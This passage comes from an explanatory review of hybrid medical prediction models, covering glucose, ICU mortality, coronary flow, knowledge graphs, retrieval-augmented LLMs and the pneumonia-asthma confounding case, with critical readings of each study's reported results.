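Zou and colleagues' solution was to add more domain knowledge. Doctors may not know how far 50 g of carbohydrate will raise a particular patient's glucose, but they know that it will rise more than with none. During training, the program therefore minimized

(1 − α) × prediction error + α × ranking penalty,

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the ranking counts.

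To calculate the ranking penalty, the program turns the predicted glucose levels into shares that add up to 1, with higher predictions getting larger shares. Suppose a model predicts an average of 8.0 mmol/litre with no carbohydrate, 7.5 with 50 g and 7.0 with 100 g. If each share is proportional to e raised to the power of the prediction, the shares are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The right answer is 100 g, so the penalty is −log(0.19), or about 1.7. A model that made the same three predictions in the opposite order would put 0.51 on the right answer and pay only 0.7. (The real program multiplies the predictions by a constant first, which makes the shares more lopsided.)

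As α rose from zero, ranking errors fell sharply in all the hybrids and purely learned models, and fastest in the hybrids. The hybrids' prediction errors barely changed over a wide range of α. At moderate values of α, the hybrids did better at both prediction and ranking than the simulator and the purely learned models. At α = 1, where only the ranking counted, every model predicted glucose poorly.

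Nobody observed the same person after all three options, so the "correct" rankings came from rules such as "more carbohydrate means higher glucose". The models were also tested on the kinds of question they had trained on. A low error shows that they had learned these rules, which is useful, but not that the rules were right for each patient.

Two further tests go somewhat beyond this. In one, the researchers trained the models on questions about carbohydrate and insulin separately, then tested them on 45 g of carbohydrate combined with different insulin doses. The ranking penalty still reduced errors in most models. In the other, they deliberately gave the most flexible hybrid wrong rankings in 5%, 10% or 20% of the training questions. Its errors rose with the share of wrong rankings, and when that share was high, weighting the rankings heavily could increase the errors further. Even so,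 using the penalty was better than leaving it out.

The comparison was reasonably fair to the purely learned models. The researchers tried 54 combinations of settings for one of them and only 6 for the most flexible hybrid, but they had already simplified that hybrid's diagram by trial and error. Beating the full simulator is weaker evidence, because they did not simplify it in this way and had to fit its 53 parameters to the same small dataset. The researchers also split the data by session, and 65 of the 78 people contributed two sessions, so the same person could appear in both the training and the test data. This may make all the models look better than they would on new people.

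### Deaths in five hospitals

Neither study tested its hybrid on measurements from another hospital. More generally, research on models that simulate how patients change over time is at an early stage. In *Medical world models in healthcare*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) screened 1,455 records and found 14 studies that met their strict definition of such a model. They describe most of the work as retrospective, limited to one task, or preclinical.

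A hybrid that predicts deaths in intensive care has had a broader test, although its domain knowledge is a grouping of diagnoses rather than a set of equations. In *A hybrid modeling framework for generalizable and interpretable predictions of ICU mortality*, Samadi, Guzman-Maldonado and colleagues (2024) trained it on 1,391 patients with influenza or pneumonia at one German hospital and tested it on 3,931 at four others. All had needed a ventilator for at least 24 hours. A learned model and a medical professional chose 12 diagnoses and sorted them into five groups: kidney failure, infection, liver failure, mental disorders and lung failure. For each group, a small learned module produces a yes or no, and a final module combines the five results.

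This structure greatly reduces what the model has to learn. Twelve diagnoses, each present or absent, can occur in 4,096 combinations, far more than 1,391 patients could cover. The five modules have only 34 combinations between them, and the final module has 32.

The researchers compared the hybrid with XGBoost, a popular form of gradient boosting, which received the same 12 diagnoses without the grouping.

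| Hospital | Patients | AUROC, XGBoost | AUROC, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 1,391 | 0.930 | 0.921 |
| Hospital 1 | 254 | 0.842 | 0.863 |
| Hospital 2 | 558 | 0.933 | 0.933 |
| Hospital 3 | 948 | 0.852 | 0.881 |
| Hospital 4 | 2,171 | 0.864 | 0.892 |

XGBoost had the higher AUROC on the patients it had trained on, but the hybrid's was higher by 0.02 to 0.03 at three of the four new hospitals. At Hospital 2 the AUROCs were equal, but XGBoost classified more patients correctly (91.8% against 89.4%). Samadi and colleagues suggest that this is because Hospital 2's patients were the most similar to those at the training hospital, which would match the propofol result. Their own figures make this doubtful, because 64% of patients at Hospital 2 died and 51% had liver failure, against 32% and 12% at the training hospital. The similarity measure compares patients' lists of diagnoses,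 so it may give high scores to hospitals that record many diagnoses per patient.

XGBoost also benefited from the expert's choice of diagnoses, so the comparison tests only whether grouping them helped. The larger problem is that hospitals assigned some of the diagnoses during the stay. A doctor on the first day would not know that a patient was going to develop liver failure shortly before death. This may also explain why mental disorders lowered the predicted risk, contrary to most earlier studies. Patients probably have to survive for a while, and wake up, before anyone can diagnose confusion. The AUROCs are therefore weak evidence of how well either model would work as an early warning.

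### Two models side by side

In some systems described as hybrids, the equations never affect the prediction. In *A hybrid ML-PBPK digital twin framework for clinically interpretable readmission risk*, Ahmed.K and Syed Masood (2026) trained XGBoost on records of about 100,000 US hospital stays by people with diabetes from 1999 to 2008. The model predicted readmission within 30 days with an AUROC of 0.686, compared with 0.65 for a random forest (another method based on decision trees) and 0.63 for logistic regression.

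Separately, they simulated exposure to metformin, a common diabetes drug, with a one-compartment model much like the drug equation above. Simulated exposure was about 50% higher with kidney impairment than with normal kidneys. The system then showed each patient's predicted risk alongside this exposure.

The simulated exposure was never an input to XGBoost, so the equations could not have improved the AUROC. Ahmed.K and Syed Masood acknowledge this and argue that the equations are useful for helping doctors see whether a high-risk patient might need a different dose. They did not test that with doctors or patients. XGBoost's most influential inputs also included the patient and hospital-stay ID numbers. These have no medical meaning but may reflect when or where a patient entered the database, and a new hospital's numbers would be different.

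### Blood flow in the coronary arteries

In cardiology, researchers have compared a neural network trained on physics simulations with the simulations themselves. A CT scan shows how narrow a coronary artery is, but not how much the narrowing restricts blood flow. To find out, a cardiologist can thread a pressure wire into the artery and divide the pressure beyond the narrowing by the pressure before it. The narrowing usually counts as significant if this ratio is 0.80 or less.

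Software can estimate this ratio from the scan by solving the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. According to *Computed Tomography-Derived Fractional Flow Reserve*, the original version needed so much computation that hospitals had to send their data to an off-site supercomputer. Siemens Healthineers, a medical technology company, trained a network to estimate the ratio faster. *Diagnostic accuracy of coronary computed tomography angiography-derived fractional flow reserve (CT-FFR)* reports that a simplified flow model calculated the ratio throughout 12,000 artificial coronary trees. The network learned from 10,000 of them, leaving 2,000 for checking. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Fractional Flow Reserve Assessment* notes that using artificial arteries exposed the network to a wide range of narrowings, vessel sizes and branching patterns.

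The network did about as well as the physics. *Artificial Intelligence Advancements in the Cardiovascular Imaging of Coronary Atherosclerosis* reports that the two were equally good at identifying significant narrowings in a registry called MACHINE. In a study by Tesche and colleagues, both had an AUROC of 0.89, against 0.61 for the CT scan alone. (Equal AUROCs do not guarantee that the two miss the same number of significant narrowings at the 0.80 cut-off.)

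A draw is roughly what one would expect, because the network was trained on a flow model's results and not on real pressure measurements. The network is faster, though, and can run in real time on a hospital's own computer. It is also likely to inherit the flow model's weaknesses. *The Anatomy of Coronary Risk* (2025) notes that flow estimates from CT are less accurate for moderate narrowings and in heavily calcified arteries. Moderate narrowings are also the ones for which doctors most need a measurement.

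Other developers have trained networks on real pressure measurements instead. The networks' reported accuracy ranges from 66% to 93%, usually in small groups of patients from one hospital, according to *Diagnostic performance of a coronary CT angiography-based deep learning model*.

Small samples are a problem for newer hybrids too. *Physics-Informed Hemodynamic Modeling for Data-Free Prediction and Sparse-Data Assimilation* (2026) combines a neural network with flow equations and uses X-ray images of the arteries rather than CT. It reports 93.8% accuracy, or 30 correct answers out of 32. The method found all nine significant narrowings, but with only nine cases the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 66%.

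### Two results from cancer research

In cancer, too, equations have sometimes added a lot and sometimes very little. *A review of mechanistic learning in mathematical oncology* (Metzcar, Jutzeler and colleagues, 2024) describes a model by Kielland and colleagues that predicted how breast cancer would respond to drug combinations. Kielland's team fitted equations for the molecular processes to data from laboratory-grown cells, then trained machine learning models to predict the remaining errors from the activity of more than 700 genes. The combination did no better than machine learning alone.

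Benzekry and colleagues had more success with neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer. They fitted equations for the growth and spread of tumours to each patient's data, then gave the resulting parameters to a regression model along with the usual clinical information. This greatly improved the model's predictions of survival. Their approach may have worked better because they fitted the equations to patients rather than to laboratory cells. But Metzcar and colleagues point out that errors in the first step of this two-step method carry over into the second, where they are hard to account for.

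## Tests on stored data: expert features, rules and retrieved medical text

Most medical knowledge is not written as equations. Doctors know which blood tests matter in asthma, which readings point to diabetes and which diseases are related, and much of the rest is in textbooks and guidelines. Researchers can build this knowledge into a learned model by choosing its inputs, adding rules or linking related diseases. They can also give relevant passages to a large language model (LLM), a learned model trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. To see what the knowledge contributed, they remove or scramble it and repeat the test, in a procedure called ablation.

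### Laboratory tests chosen by experts

In *Feature engineering with clinical expert knowledge* (2020), Roe, Jawa and colleagues used 7,777 records from MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston hospital, to predict which intensive care patients with asthma would die in hospital. A program searched for laboratory tests with results from before and after a prescription or procedure, and found 753 such pairings that were common enough to study. Clinical experts kept the 82 pairings that made sense for asthma, which involved only 11 laboratory tests.

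The researchers then trained models on results from the first 48 hours, using either those 11 tests or the tests ranked highest by a statistical method.

| Laboratory tests | AUROC, logistic regression | AUROC, gradient boosting | AUROC, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 8 in the ranking | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Top 16 in the ranking | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Top 42 in the ranking | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
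| 11 chosen by experts | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The experts' choice of tests made the models smaller but did not improve their accuracy. Each test supplied five numbers for every hour, so cutting the number of tests from 42 to 11 reduced the inputs from 10,080 to 2,640. The number of inputs the logistic regression used fell from 1,058 to 614.

The experts did add something, though, because their 11 tests worked better than the 16 that ranked highest. A better automatic method might have matched the experts, since the ranking for logistic regression scored each test separately and could pick several that carried the same information. Adding age, sex and ethnicity mattered more than either way of choosing tests, and raised the AUROC of the logistic regression to 0.73 with 42 tests and 0.72 with 11.

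### Adding a diabetes protocol

Several experiments have reused the data on the 768 women from the first section and the two guideline rules that predict diabetes from body mass index and glucose. In *Evaluating Machine Learning Models against Clinical Protocols*, Sirocchi, Suffian and colleagues again penalized a neural network more heavily for errors that the rules would have avoided. This time they tried different penalties and repeated the test 100 times.

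Multiplying the penalty by about 2.5 worked best. The network then caught 69% of the women who developed diabetes, up from 60%, while the share of its positive predictions that were right fell from 68% to 66%. Accuracy went from 76.2% to 76.5%, a difference that chance could easily explain. With a multiplier above three, the network was less accurate than the ordinary one.

The rules themselves may not have produced the extra detections. They correctly classify roughly 150 women who developed diabetes and 50 who did not, so raising the penalty for errors on these cases mostly raises the penalty for missing diabetes. This can also be done without rules. In *Integrating Symbolic Knowledge and Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Sirocchi and Montagna trained a somewhat different network on the same records and gave more weight to every woman with diabetes. It detected 75% of these women, with an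 accuracy of 75.2%.

Sirocchi and Montagna then built the rules into the structure of two models. They gave the network fixed modules that calculate whether each rule applies, which raised detection to 78% and accuracy to 75.9%. They also forced a decision tree to begin with the two rules, and its accuracy fell from 72.1% to 67.6%. The network's small gain in accuracy did not recur in another experiment, where the researchers divided the data differently and adding the rules lowered accuracy from 77.1% to 74.1%.

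The rules alone were right for 76.4% of the women, if everyone they don't cover counts as healthy. That is slightly better than the network with the rules built in, although the rules identified only 57% of the women who developed diabetes.

The gain in consistency was clearer. Among the women whom the rules had classified correctly, the network with the altered penalty was also right for 97%, against 90% for the ordinary network. This could matter to a hospital that doesn't want a new tool to make mistakes its existing protocol avoids, but the altered penalty rewards exactly this kind of consistency.

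### Sending disagreements to a specialist

Rules and a learned model can also work separately, with a specialist seeing the patient when the two disagree. Tachmazidis, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *A hybrid AI approach for supporting clinical diagnosis*, built such a system for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in adults and tested it on the records of 69 patients in the north of England.

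An expert in adult ADHD supplied the rules in three interviews. If a patient scores low on a standard diagnostic interview, the answer is no. If the score is high but there are several signs of other problems, such as anxiety or drug misuse, the patient goes to a specialist. Otherwise the answer is yes. The learned model, a decision tree, always answers yes or no. The combined system gives an answer only if the rules and the tree agree.

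| System | Patients given an answer | Wrong answers | Patients sent to a specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 38 | 3 | 31 |
| Learned model alone | 69 | 8 | 0 |
| Rules and model | 35 | 3 | 34 |

The paper's abstract reports 95% accuracy for the combined system, but this counts all 34 referrals as correct. A system that referred every patient to a specialist would score 100% by that method. The system gave 35 patients an answer, and 32 of those answers (91%) were right.

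Adding the model to the rules sent three more patients to a specialist, and the rules had been right about all three. It removed none of the rules' mistakes, because the model made the same ones. Suppose a specialist's assessment costs c, a wrong diagnosis costs e, and specialists are always right. The costs are then

- rules alone: 31c + 3e
- model alone: 8e
- rules and model: 34c + 3e
- a specialist for everyone: 69c.

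The combination always costs three assessments more than the rules alone. The rules alone are cheapest if a wrong diagnosis costs between about 6 and 13 times as much as an assessment. Below that range the model alone is cheaper, and above it sending everyone to a specialist is cheaper.

With only 69 patients, a few different cases could change this ranking. Tachmazidis and colleagues expect that, with more patients, the model will sometimes be right where the rules are wrong, and disagreement between the two would then reveal some of the rules' errors. As with averaging, this will happen less often if their errors are highly correlated. Both used the same diagnostic interview here, which makes shared errors more likely.

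### Diseases and their relatives

Hospitals record diagnoses as codes, and a neural network normally has to learn each code's meaning from scratch. This is difficult when few patients have the disease. Medical classifications can help because they place each disease in a narrow category within successively broader ones.

Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *GRAM*, used such a hierarchy. Their network represents each disease and each category as a list of numbers, which it adjusts during training. Before making a prediction, it replaces the disease's own list, e₀, with a weighted average of that list and those of its categories:

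g = a₀e₀ + a₁e₁ + a₂e₂ + …

The network also learns the weights (a₀, a₁ and so on), which add up to 1. Most of the weight went to the broadest category for a rare type of collapsed lung, but to the disease itself for ordinary high blood pressure, which was very common in the records.

The researchers also tested a scrambled version in which each disease received five categories at random. The table shows how well the networks predicted heart failure. The full training set contained about 23,000 patients.

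| Version | AUROC, 10% of training data | AUROC, 50% | AUROC, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real hierarchy | 0.798 | 0.837 | 0.845 |
| No hierarchy | 0.781 | 0.816 | 0.831 |
| Scrambled hierarchy | 0.764 | 0.814 | 0.823 |
| No hierarchy, but starting values from diseases that occur together | 0.793 | 0.826 | 0.834 |

The content of the hierarchy clearly helped, by 0.013 to 0.022 over a network without a hierarchy. The benefit did not shrink steadily as the data grew, although the algebra suggests that it eventually should. Data can replace some of this knowledge, as the last row shows. Counting which diagnoses appeared in the same visits gave about 70% of the hierarchy's benefit with a tenth of the patients, but only about 16% with all of them.

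Choi and colleagues also predicted the diagnoses at a patient's next visit, using MIMIC-III. For the second-rarest fifth of diagnoses, the network without a hierarchy had the correct diagnosis among its top 20 predictions 7% of the time. Adding the real hierarchy raised this to 10%, and to 18% when the researchers also set the starting values using the hierarchy and which diagnoses occurred in the same visits. For the most common fifth, all three versions scored between 62% and 64%. A much simpler method, replacing every diagnosis with the category directly above it, reached 13% on the second-rarest fifth, compared with 10% for the hierarchy without those starting values.

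### Scrambled medical knowledge

Besides categories, a knowledge graph holds relations such as "causes" or "treats" that link diseases, drugs, genes and symptoms. Systems that use these graphs often predict better than systems that don't, but the two groups usually differ in other ways too.

*Import What You Need* (Chen, Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared ten such systems and simpler networks at predicting the diagnoses at a patient's next visit. It measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which is higher when a model ranks true diagnoses above false ones and is given here on a scale from 0 to 100. On MIMIC-III, GRAM scored 27.2, while a Transformer, a general type of neural network, scored 29.8 with no added medical knowledge. On MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the database, GRAM scored higher than the Transformer, 30.6 to 29.3.

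The researchers' own system did best on both. At each visit, it either adds facts from a knowledge graph or skips this step. Training rewards it when the added facts improve the prediction and penalizes it for adding new nodes to the graph. It scored about 34 on MIMIC-III, four points above the Transformer. Because the two systems also differ in design, the gap doesn't measure how much the medical knowledge contributed.

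A better test is to scramble the graph and keep the rest of the system. In *KAT-GNN*, Lin, Kuo and colleagues (2025) linked diagnoses or measurements close together in SNOMED CT, a large catalogue of clinical terms, and compared these links with random ones. With diagnoses, the AUROC was 0.765 for the medical links and 0.759 for the random ones. With measurements such as blood tests, it was 0.924 and 0.923. These differences suggest that the correct medical links contributed very little, although the abstract describes the added knowledge as a significant contributor to performance.

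In some cases, the content of the domain knowledge seems not to matter. Some networks for genetic data connect each gene only to the biological pathways it belongs to, which leaves far fewer connections to learn. *Sparsity is All You Need* (2025) compared such networks with versions that used random pathways, and the random versions often did as well or better. This is probably because having fewer connections prevents the network from fitting chance patterns, whichever connections remain.

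Scrambling can also exaggerate the value of knowledge, because false links may do harm. In *Interpretable Perturbation Modeling Through Biomedical Knowledge Graphs* (2025), a network predicted how drugs change gene activity. Shuffling the links in its graph cut its score from 0.708 to 0.537, which was worse than networks without a graph, so much of the drop was due to harm from the false links. Similarly, with a tenth of the data, GRAM scored 0.034 higher with the real hierarchy than with a scrambled one, but only 0.017 higher than with no hierarchy.

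A convincing test therefore needs to compare results with the real graph, a scrambled graph and no graph. *HypKG* (2025) reports that replacing the information from a knowledge graph with random numbers made predictions worse on two sets of patient records, but the random numbers may themselves have caused some of the decline.

### Giving medical text to a language model

An LLM's training data already includes a great deal of medical text. Developers can add more medical knowledge by training the model further on such text, or by having a program retrieve relevant passages for each question, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. The program turns the question and every stored passage into lists of numbers, finds the passages whose numbers are most similar to the question's, and gives them to the LLM along with the question.

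In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) asked eighteen medical experts to check each step of this process. They used two LLMs, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, and 200 questions. Half the questions came from patients and half were in the style of American medical licensing exams. For each question, the researchers listed the facts a good answer must contain, 1,924 in all.

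Retrieval made the answers slightly worse. The share of GPT-4o's answers that the experts judged factual fell from 68% to 62%, and Llama's fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. Both models also left out slightly more of the required facts.

The first failure was in the search. Only 22% of the retrieved passages were relevant, and for 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages was relevant. A similarity search can return text that is on the right topic but doesn't answer the question, or text on the wrong topic. When someone asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the program retrieved passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama used them in its answer.

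The second failure was that the models used the passages poorly. GPT-4o cited just under half of the relevant passages it received, and Llama cited 27%. More than half of the retrieved passages they cited were irrelevant. In one answer, GPT-4o gave 400 mg as the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study that had used that dose but had not examined its safety.

The table shows how these failures relate to missing facts. The percentages are the share of required facts that appeared in the answers.

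| Passage supporting the fact | GPT-4o, no retrieval | GPT-4o, retrieval | Llama, no retrieval | Llama, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found and cited | 63.7% | 66.8% | 51.9% | 57.1% |
| Found but not cited | 63.2% | 58.8% | 52.0% | 50.7% |
| Not found | 58.1% | 56.4% | 46.7% | 39.4% |

Retrieval helped when the program found the right passage and the model cited it. Otherwise, the models tended to leave out facts that they had included without any help. For Llama, the largest loss came when the search failed. For GPT-4o, it came when the model ignored a passage that the search had found. (The researchers sorted the facts into these groups afterwards, so other differences between the facts may explain part of the pattern.)

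Kim and colleagues then tried to fix both steps. They had the LLM reason about the question first, used that reasoning to improve the search, and trained a filter on the experts' ratings to remove irrelevant passages. They tested this on 1,278 cases published in *JAMA*, a medical journal. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same model without retrieval.

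| Model | Ordinary retrieval | Improved retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.3 | +5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −0.7 | +3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −2.2 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

Chance could explain the first three losses from ordinary retrieval. The improved version helped the weaker models most and did not help GPT-5.4, the strongest of the four. Kim and colleagues suggest that strong models already know most of what is in common medical texts, so the passages add little but can still mislead. Even with the improved version, experts judged 36% of the passages that Llama-3.1-8B cited in a sample of the *JAMA* cases to be irrelevant. In one child's case, the model first favored the wrong infection, so the improved search looked for evidence about that infection and missed the right one.

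These tests mostly cover established knowledge. Retrieval may be more useful for a guideline published after the model's training, a hospital's own protocol or a patient's earlier records, since the model cannot have learned these in training. Kim and colleagues note that tests like theirs rarely include such material.

The same pattern held for MedGemma-27B, an LLM further trained on medical text. Retrieval affected it much as it affected general models of similar accuracy. Finding out whether the medical training itself had made MedGemma more accurate would require a comparison with the same model before that training.

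Structured knowledge can help an LLM more than ordinary passages do, at least when the model is weak at the task. *MedRAG* (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B with correct facts from a knowledge graph, with facts about a random group of diseases, and with no added facts. The correct facts raised its diagnostic accuracy by an average of 19% to 27%, depending on how specific the diagnosis had to be. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o facts from a knowledge graph for predicting diagnoses on MIMIC-III, its score rose from 21.8 to 25.6, still below the 29.8 of the Transformer, which had been trained on such records.

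An LLM can also supply the knowledge for another model. The intensive care model tested in five German hospitals relied partly on a medical professional to choose and group diagnoses. In *GPT-4o and the quest for machine learning interpretability*, Samadi, Nikulina and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o describe how each of a patient's measurements affects the risk of death. A program grouped the measurements by the wording of these descriptions, and a physician checked the groups. Among 3,260 later patients at the same hospital, the resulting model was about as accurate as an XGBoost model that did not use the groups. The earlier hybrid had shown its advantage mainly at other hospitals, but this test did not include any.

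### When experts' labels hold a model back

Experts also shape a model when they provide the answers it learns from. Radiologists grade knee arthritis by looking for particular signs on an X-ray. A network trained to reproduce their grades will tend to ignore anything the grading system leaves out, even if it matters to patients.

In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) instead trained a network to predict patients' reported pain from knee X-rays. Its predictions explained more of the pain than radiologists' grades did, especially the gap in pain between Black patients and others. The grades accounted for 9% of that gap and the network's predictions for 43%, which suggests that much of the unexplained pain came from something visible in the knee that the grades didn't capture. The network still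 depended on medical knowledge, since people had to choose knee X-rays as the place to look, but it did better because it learned from patients' reports of pain rather than experts' judgments.

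## Causal structure: what it is needed for, and whether it improves prediction

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one set of records, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still decided the networks were too risky to use on patients, because another of their models had learned that people with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

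Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that this pattern was real. Patients with a history of asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that sent them home because of their low predicted risk would have denied them the treatment that made their risk low.

### How treatment can hide a risk

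The invented figures below show how this can happen. Suppose that the patients in each row are otherwise alike.

| Patients | Deaths in intensive care | Deaths in ordinary care | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 with asthma | 45 of 900 (5%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 75 (7.5%) |
| 1,000 without asthma | 4 of 100 (4%) | 108 of 900 (12%) | 112 (11.2%) |

Asthma raises the risk of death whether or not a patient receives intensive care. But most patients with asthma receive intensive care and most others don't, so a model whose only input is asthma status will predict a lower risk for patients with asthma.

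Whether that model is wrong depends on the question. If someone asks how likely a patient with asthma is to die while the hospital goes on treating patients as before, 7.5% is the right answer. If a doctor asks how intensive care changes that risk, the right answer is 5% with it and 30% without it. Caruana (2022) made the same distinction in a talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, saying that the original pneumonia model is good enough for a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. Similarly, the glucose models could predict accurately while getting the effects of food and insulin backwards.

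### A model that doctors can read and edit

The researchers in the 1990s found the asthma pattern only because one of their models was a list of readable rules. They assumed the neural networks had learned it too. They could have corrected that one mistake, but they couldn't tell what other mistakes the networks contained. Pregnant women, for instance, might also receive more aggressive treatment and so look safer than they are. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern, but they could see and change the weight it gave to asthma.

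Caruana and colleagues later built a more accurate model that doctors could still read, using the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, 11% of whom died. This type of model, a generalized additive model, gives each patient a score:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Each x is a fact about the patient, such as age or temperature, each f is a curve that the model learns from the data, and b sets the average risk. The risk of death is 1/(1 + e^(−score)). A score of −2.2 means a risk of 10%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which would raise that risk to at least 23%. Because the score is a sum, a doctor can inspect each curve separately.

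The best version, which also included ten terms for pairs of facts, had an AUROC of 0.857. Logistic regression reached 0.843 and a random forest 0.846, so making the model readable did not make it less accurate. For the earlier project, medical experts had used their domain knowledge to divide age and test results into clinically meaningful ranges, but using these ranges instead of the exact values lowered the new model's AUROC by about 0.01.

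The new model also learned that asthma was protective. It learned the same about chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which nobody on the earlier project had noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that patients with these histories, too, received earlier or more aggressive care.

A doctor can correct the asthma term by setting it to zero or by making it raise the risk. With the invented figures, setting it to zero would give everyone a predicted risk of about 9%. That predicts deaths under existing care less accurately than before, since the true risks are 7.5% for patients with asthma and 11.2% for those without. It is also far below the 30% risk that patients with asthma would face without intensive care, and a hospital that sent home everyone with a predicted risk below 10% would still send them home. The edit removes a false reassurance, but it doesn't tell the doctor the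 risk without intensive care.

### Whether the edits are right

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that lets doctors edit such curves. A physician and several researchers used it on the same pneumonia model and set the contribution of asthma to zero. They called this a conservative edit and said that further experiments were needed to see whether the risk should be higher. The most direct experiment would withhold intensive care from some patients with asthma, which *Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017) rules out as unethical.

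Other evidence casts doubt on the explanation behind the edit. *Asthma Associated with Decreased Sepsis-Related Mortality* (Zein and Erzurum, 2017) compared 23,386 people with asthma and 203,603 without it in American hospitals. All had pneumonia, a urinary infection or a skin infection. After adjustment for age, sex, income and other illnesses, those with asthma had 59% lower odds of death. Their odds of entering intensive care were also about 20% lower, with an uncertainty range of 1% to 36%. If intensive care explained their better survival, we would expect them to have received more of it.

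Zein and Erzurum suspect that the overactive immune response in asthma helps to clear infections. The results of *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients with severe sepsis* fit this idea. Among its patients, all of whom were already in intensive care, 34% of those without asthma died within 28 days, compared with 22% of those with stable asthma. Going to intensive care therefore can't explain the difference. But only 125 patients had stable asthma, and the death rates aren't adjusted for other differences between the groups.

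People with asthma may also come to hospital when they are less ill. *Severity and outcomes of community acquired pneumonia* (Montull, Moreno and colleagues) followed 4,079 pneumonia patients, including 139 with asthma. Those with asthma were nine years younger on average and had milder pneumonia at admission. The pneumonia model accounted for age and many signs of severity, so this difference could explain the model's result only if the model did not fully capture it.

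The best-known example of experts correcting a model therefore rests on a plausible explanation that nobody has tested directly. The evidence does not show that hospitals can safely send these patients home. Treatment may also have changed since the 1990s, when intensive care could have mattered more.

A German study tested clinicians' edits on a larger scale. In *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model* (Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues, 2022), two senior physicians and the model's developer spent four hours inspecting 85 curves and removed 18. Some of the removed curves contradicted medical knowledge, some reflected quirks in how the hospital collected data, and others made no sense to the team.

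| Version of the model | AUROC on later patients |
|---|---|
| 80 curves for single facts | 0.681 |
| The same, plus 5 terms for pairs of facts | 0.646 |
| After the team removed 18 of the 85 | 0.680 |

Hegselmann and colleagues report that the inspection improved performance. However, the 18 terms removed included all five terms for pairs of facts, and the model had done just as well before those five were added. Removing the other 13 made almost no difference to the AUROC.

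The inspection revealed that the hospital had changed how it measured blood clotting, so five curves based on the old method were no longer valid. But the team noticed that its members tended to invent explanations for curves without clear evidence, and the researchers expect that another team would often have made different choices.

We can't tell from accuracy on stored data whether such an edit is right. If doctors treat the test patients in the same way as the training patients, a model that keeps the asthma pattern will predict their deaths better than one without it. Wang and colleagues found a small loss of accuracy of this kind when they raised the predicted risk for people over 100, which the model had put well below the risk for people 20 years younger. The edit produced two more false alarms in a sample of 5,000 patients.

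Editing can also erase useful information. The pneumonia model's predicted risk jumped by almost five percentage points between the ages of 86 and 87, and the physician's team smoothed it out. Caruana and colleagues had suggested that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently, though the jump could also have been a quirk of the model. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* found similar jumps at certain levels of blood urea in pneumonia records from 1989. The underlying risk should rise smoothly with urea, so a jump suggests that doctors change the treatment at a cut-off, which a hospital might do better to review than to hide by smoothing the model.

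### Common causes and consequences

To estimate what a treatment does, researchers need to know why some patients received it. They often record their assumptions in a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The invented asthma example has three arrows:

- asthma → intensive care
- asthma → death
- intensive care → death.

Here asthma affects both whether patients get intensive care and whether they die, so it confounds any comparison of treated and untreated patients. In the table, 49 of the 1,000 patients in intensive care died (4.9%), against 138 of the 1,000 in ordinary care (13.8%). Intensive care treats mostly people with asthma, who would be at much higher risk without that care, so the difference of about 9 deaths per 100 patients is not a reliable estimate of how many lives it saves.

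To adjust for asthma, researchers calculate the death rate separately for people with and without it, then average the two according to how common asthma is among all the patients:

risk if everyone had treatment T = Σ (risk with T in group z) × (share of patients in group z).

Half of the patients have asthma. If everyone had intensive care, the risk would be 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 4% = 4.5%. If everyone had ordinary care, it would be 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 12% = 21%. Intensive care therefore saves about 16 patients in 100, nearly twice the estimate from the simple comparison.

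Adjusting for more variables can make an estimate of a treatment's effect worse. Suppose that intensive care saves lives by keeping patients' oxygen levels up. Comparing only patients whose oxygen stayed normal would hide most of the benefit, because it would leave out the patients whose oxygen fell for lack of treatment. Doutreligne, Struja and colleagues (2023), in *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making*, therefore advise researchers not to adjust for any variable the treatment may have changed, even if it predicts death well.

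A variable that two things both influence can create a link between them. Hospital admission may do this for asthma and the severity of pneumonia. Suppose asthma has no effect on deaths from pneumonia, and a town has 1,000 pneumonia patients with asthma and 1,000 without. In each group, 200 patients are severely ill, and 30% of them die. Of the other 800, whose cases are mild, 2.5% die. The hospital admits every severe case. Because it is more cautious about asthma, it also admits half of the mild cases with asthma, compared with a tenth of those without.

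| Admitted patients | Severe | Mild | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 200 | 400 | 70 of 600 (12%) |
| Without asthma | 200 | 80 | 62 of 280 (22%) |

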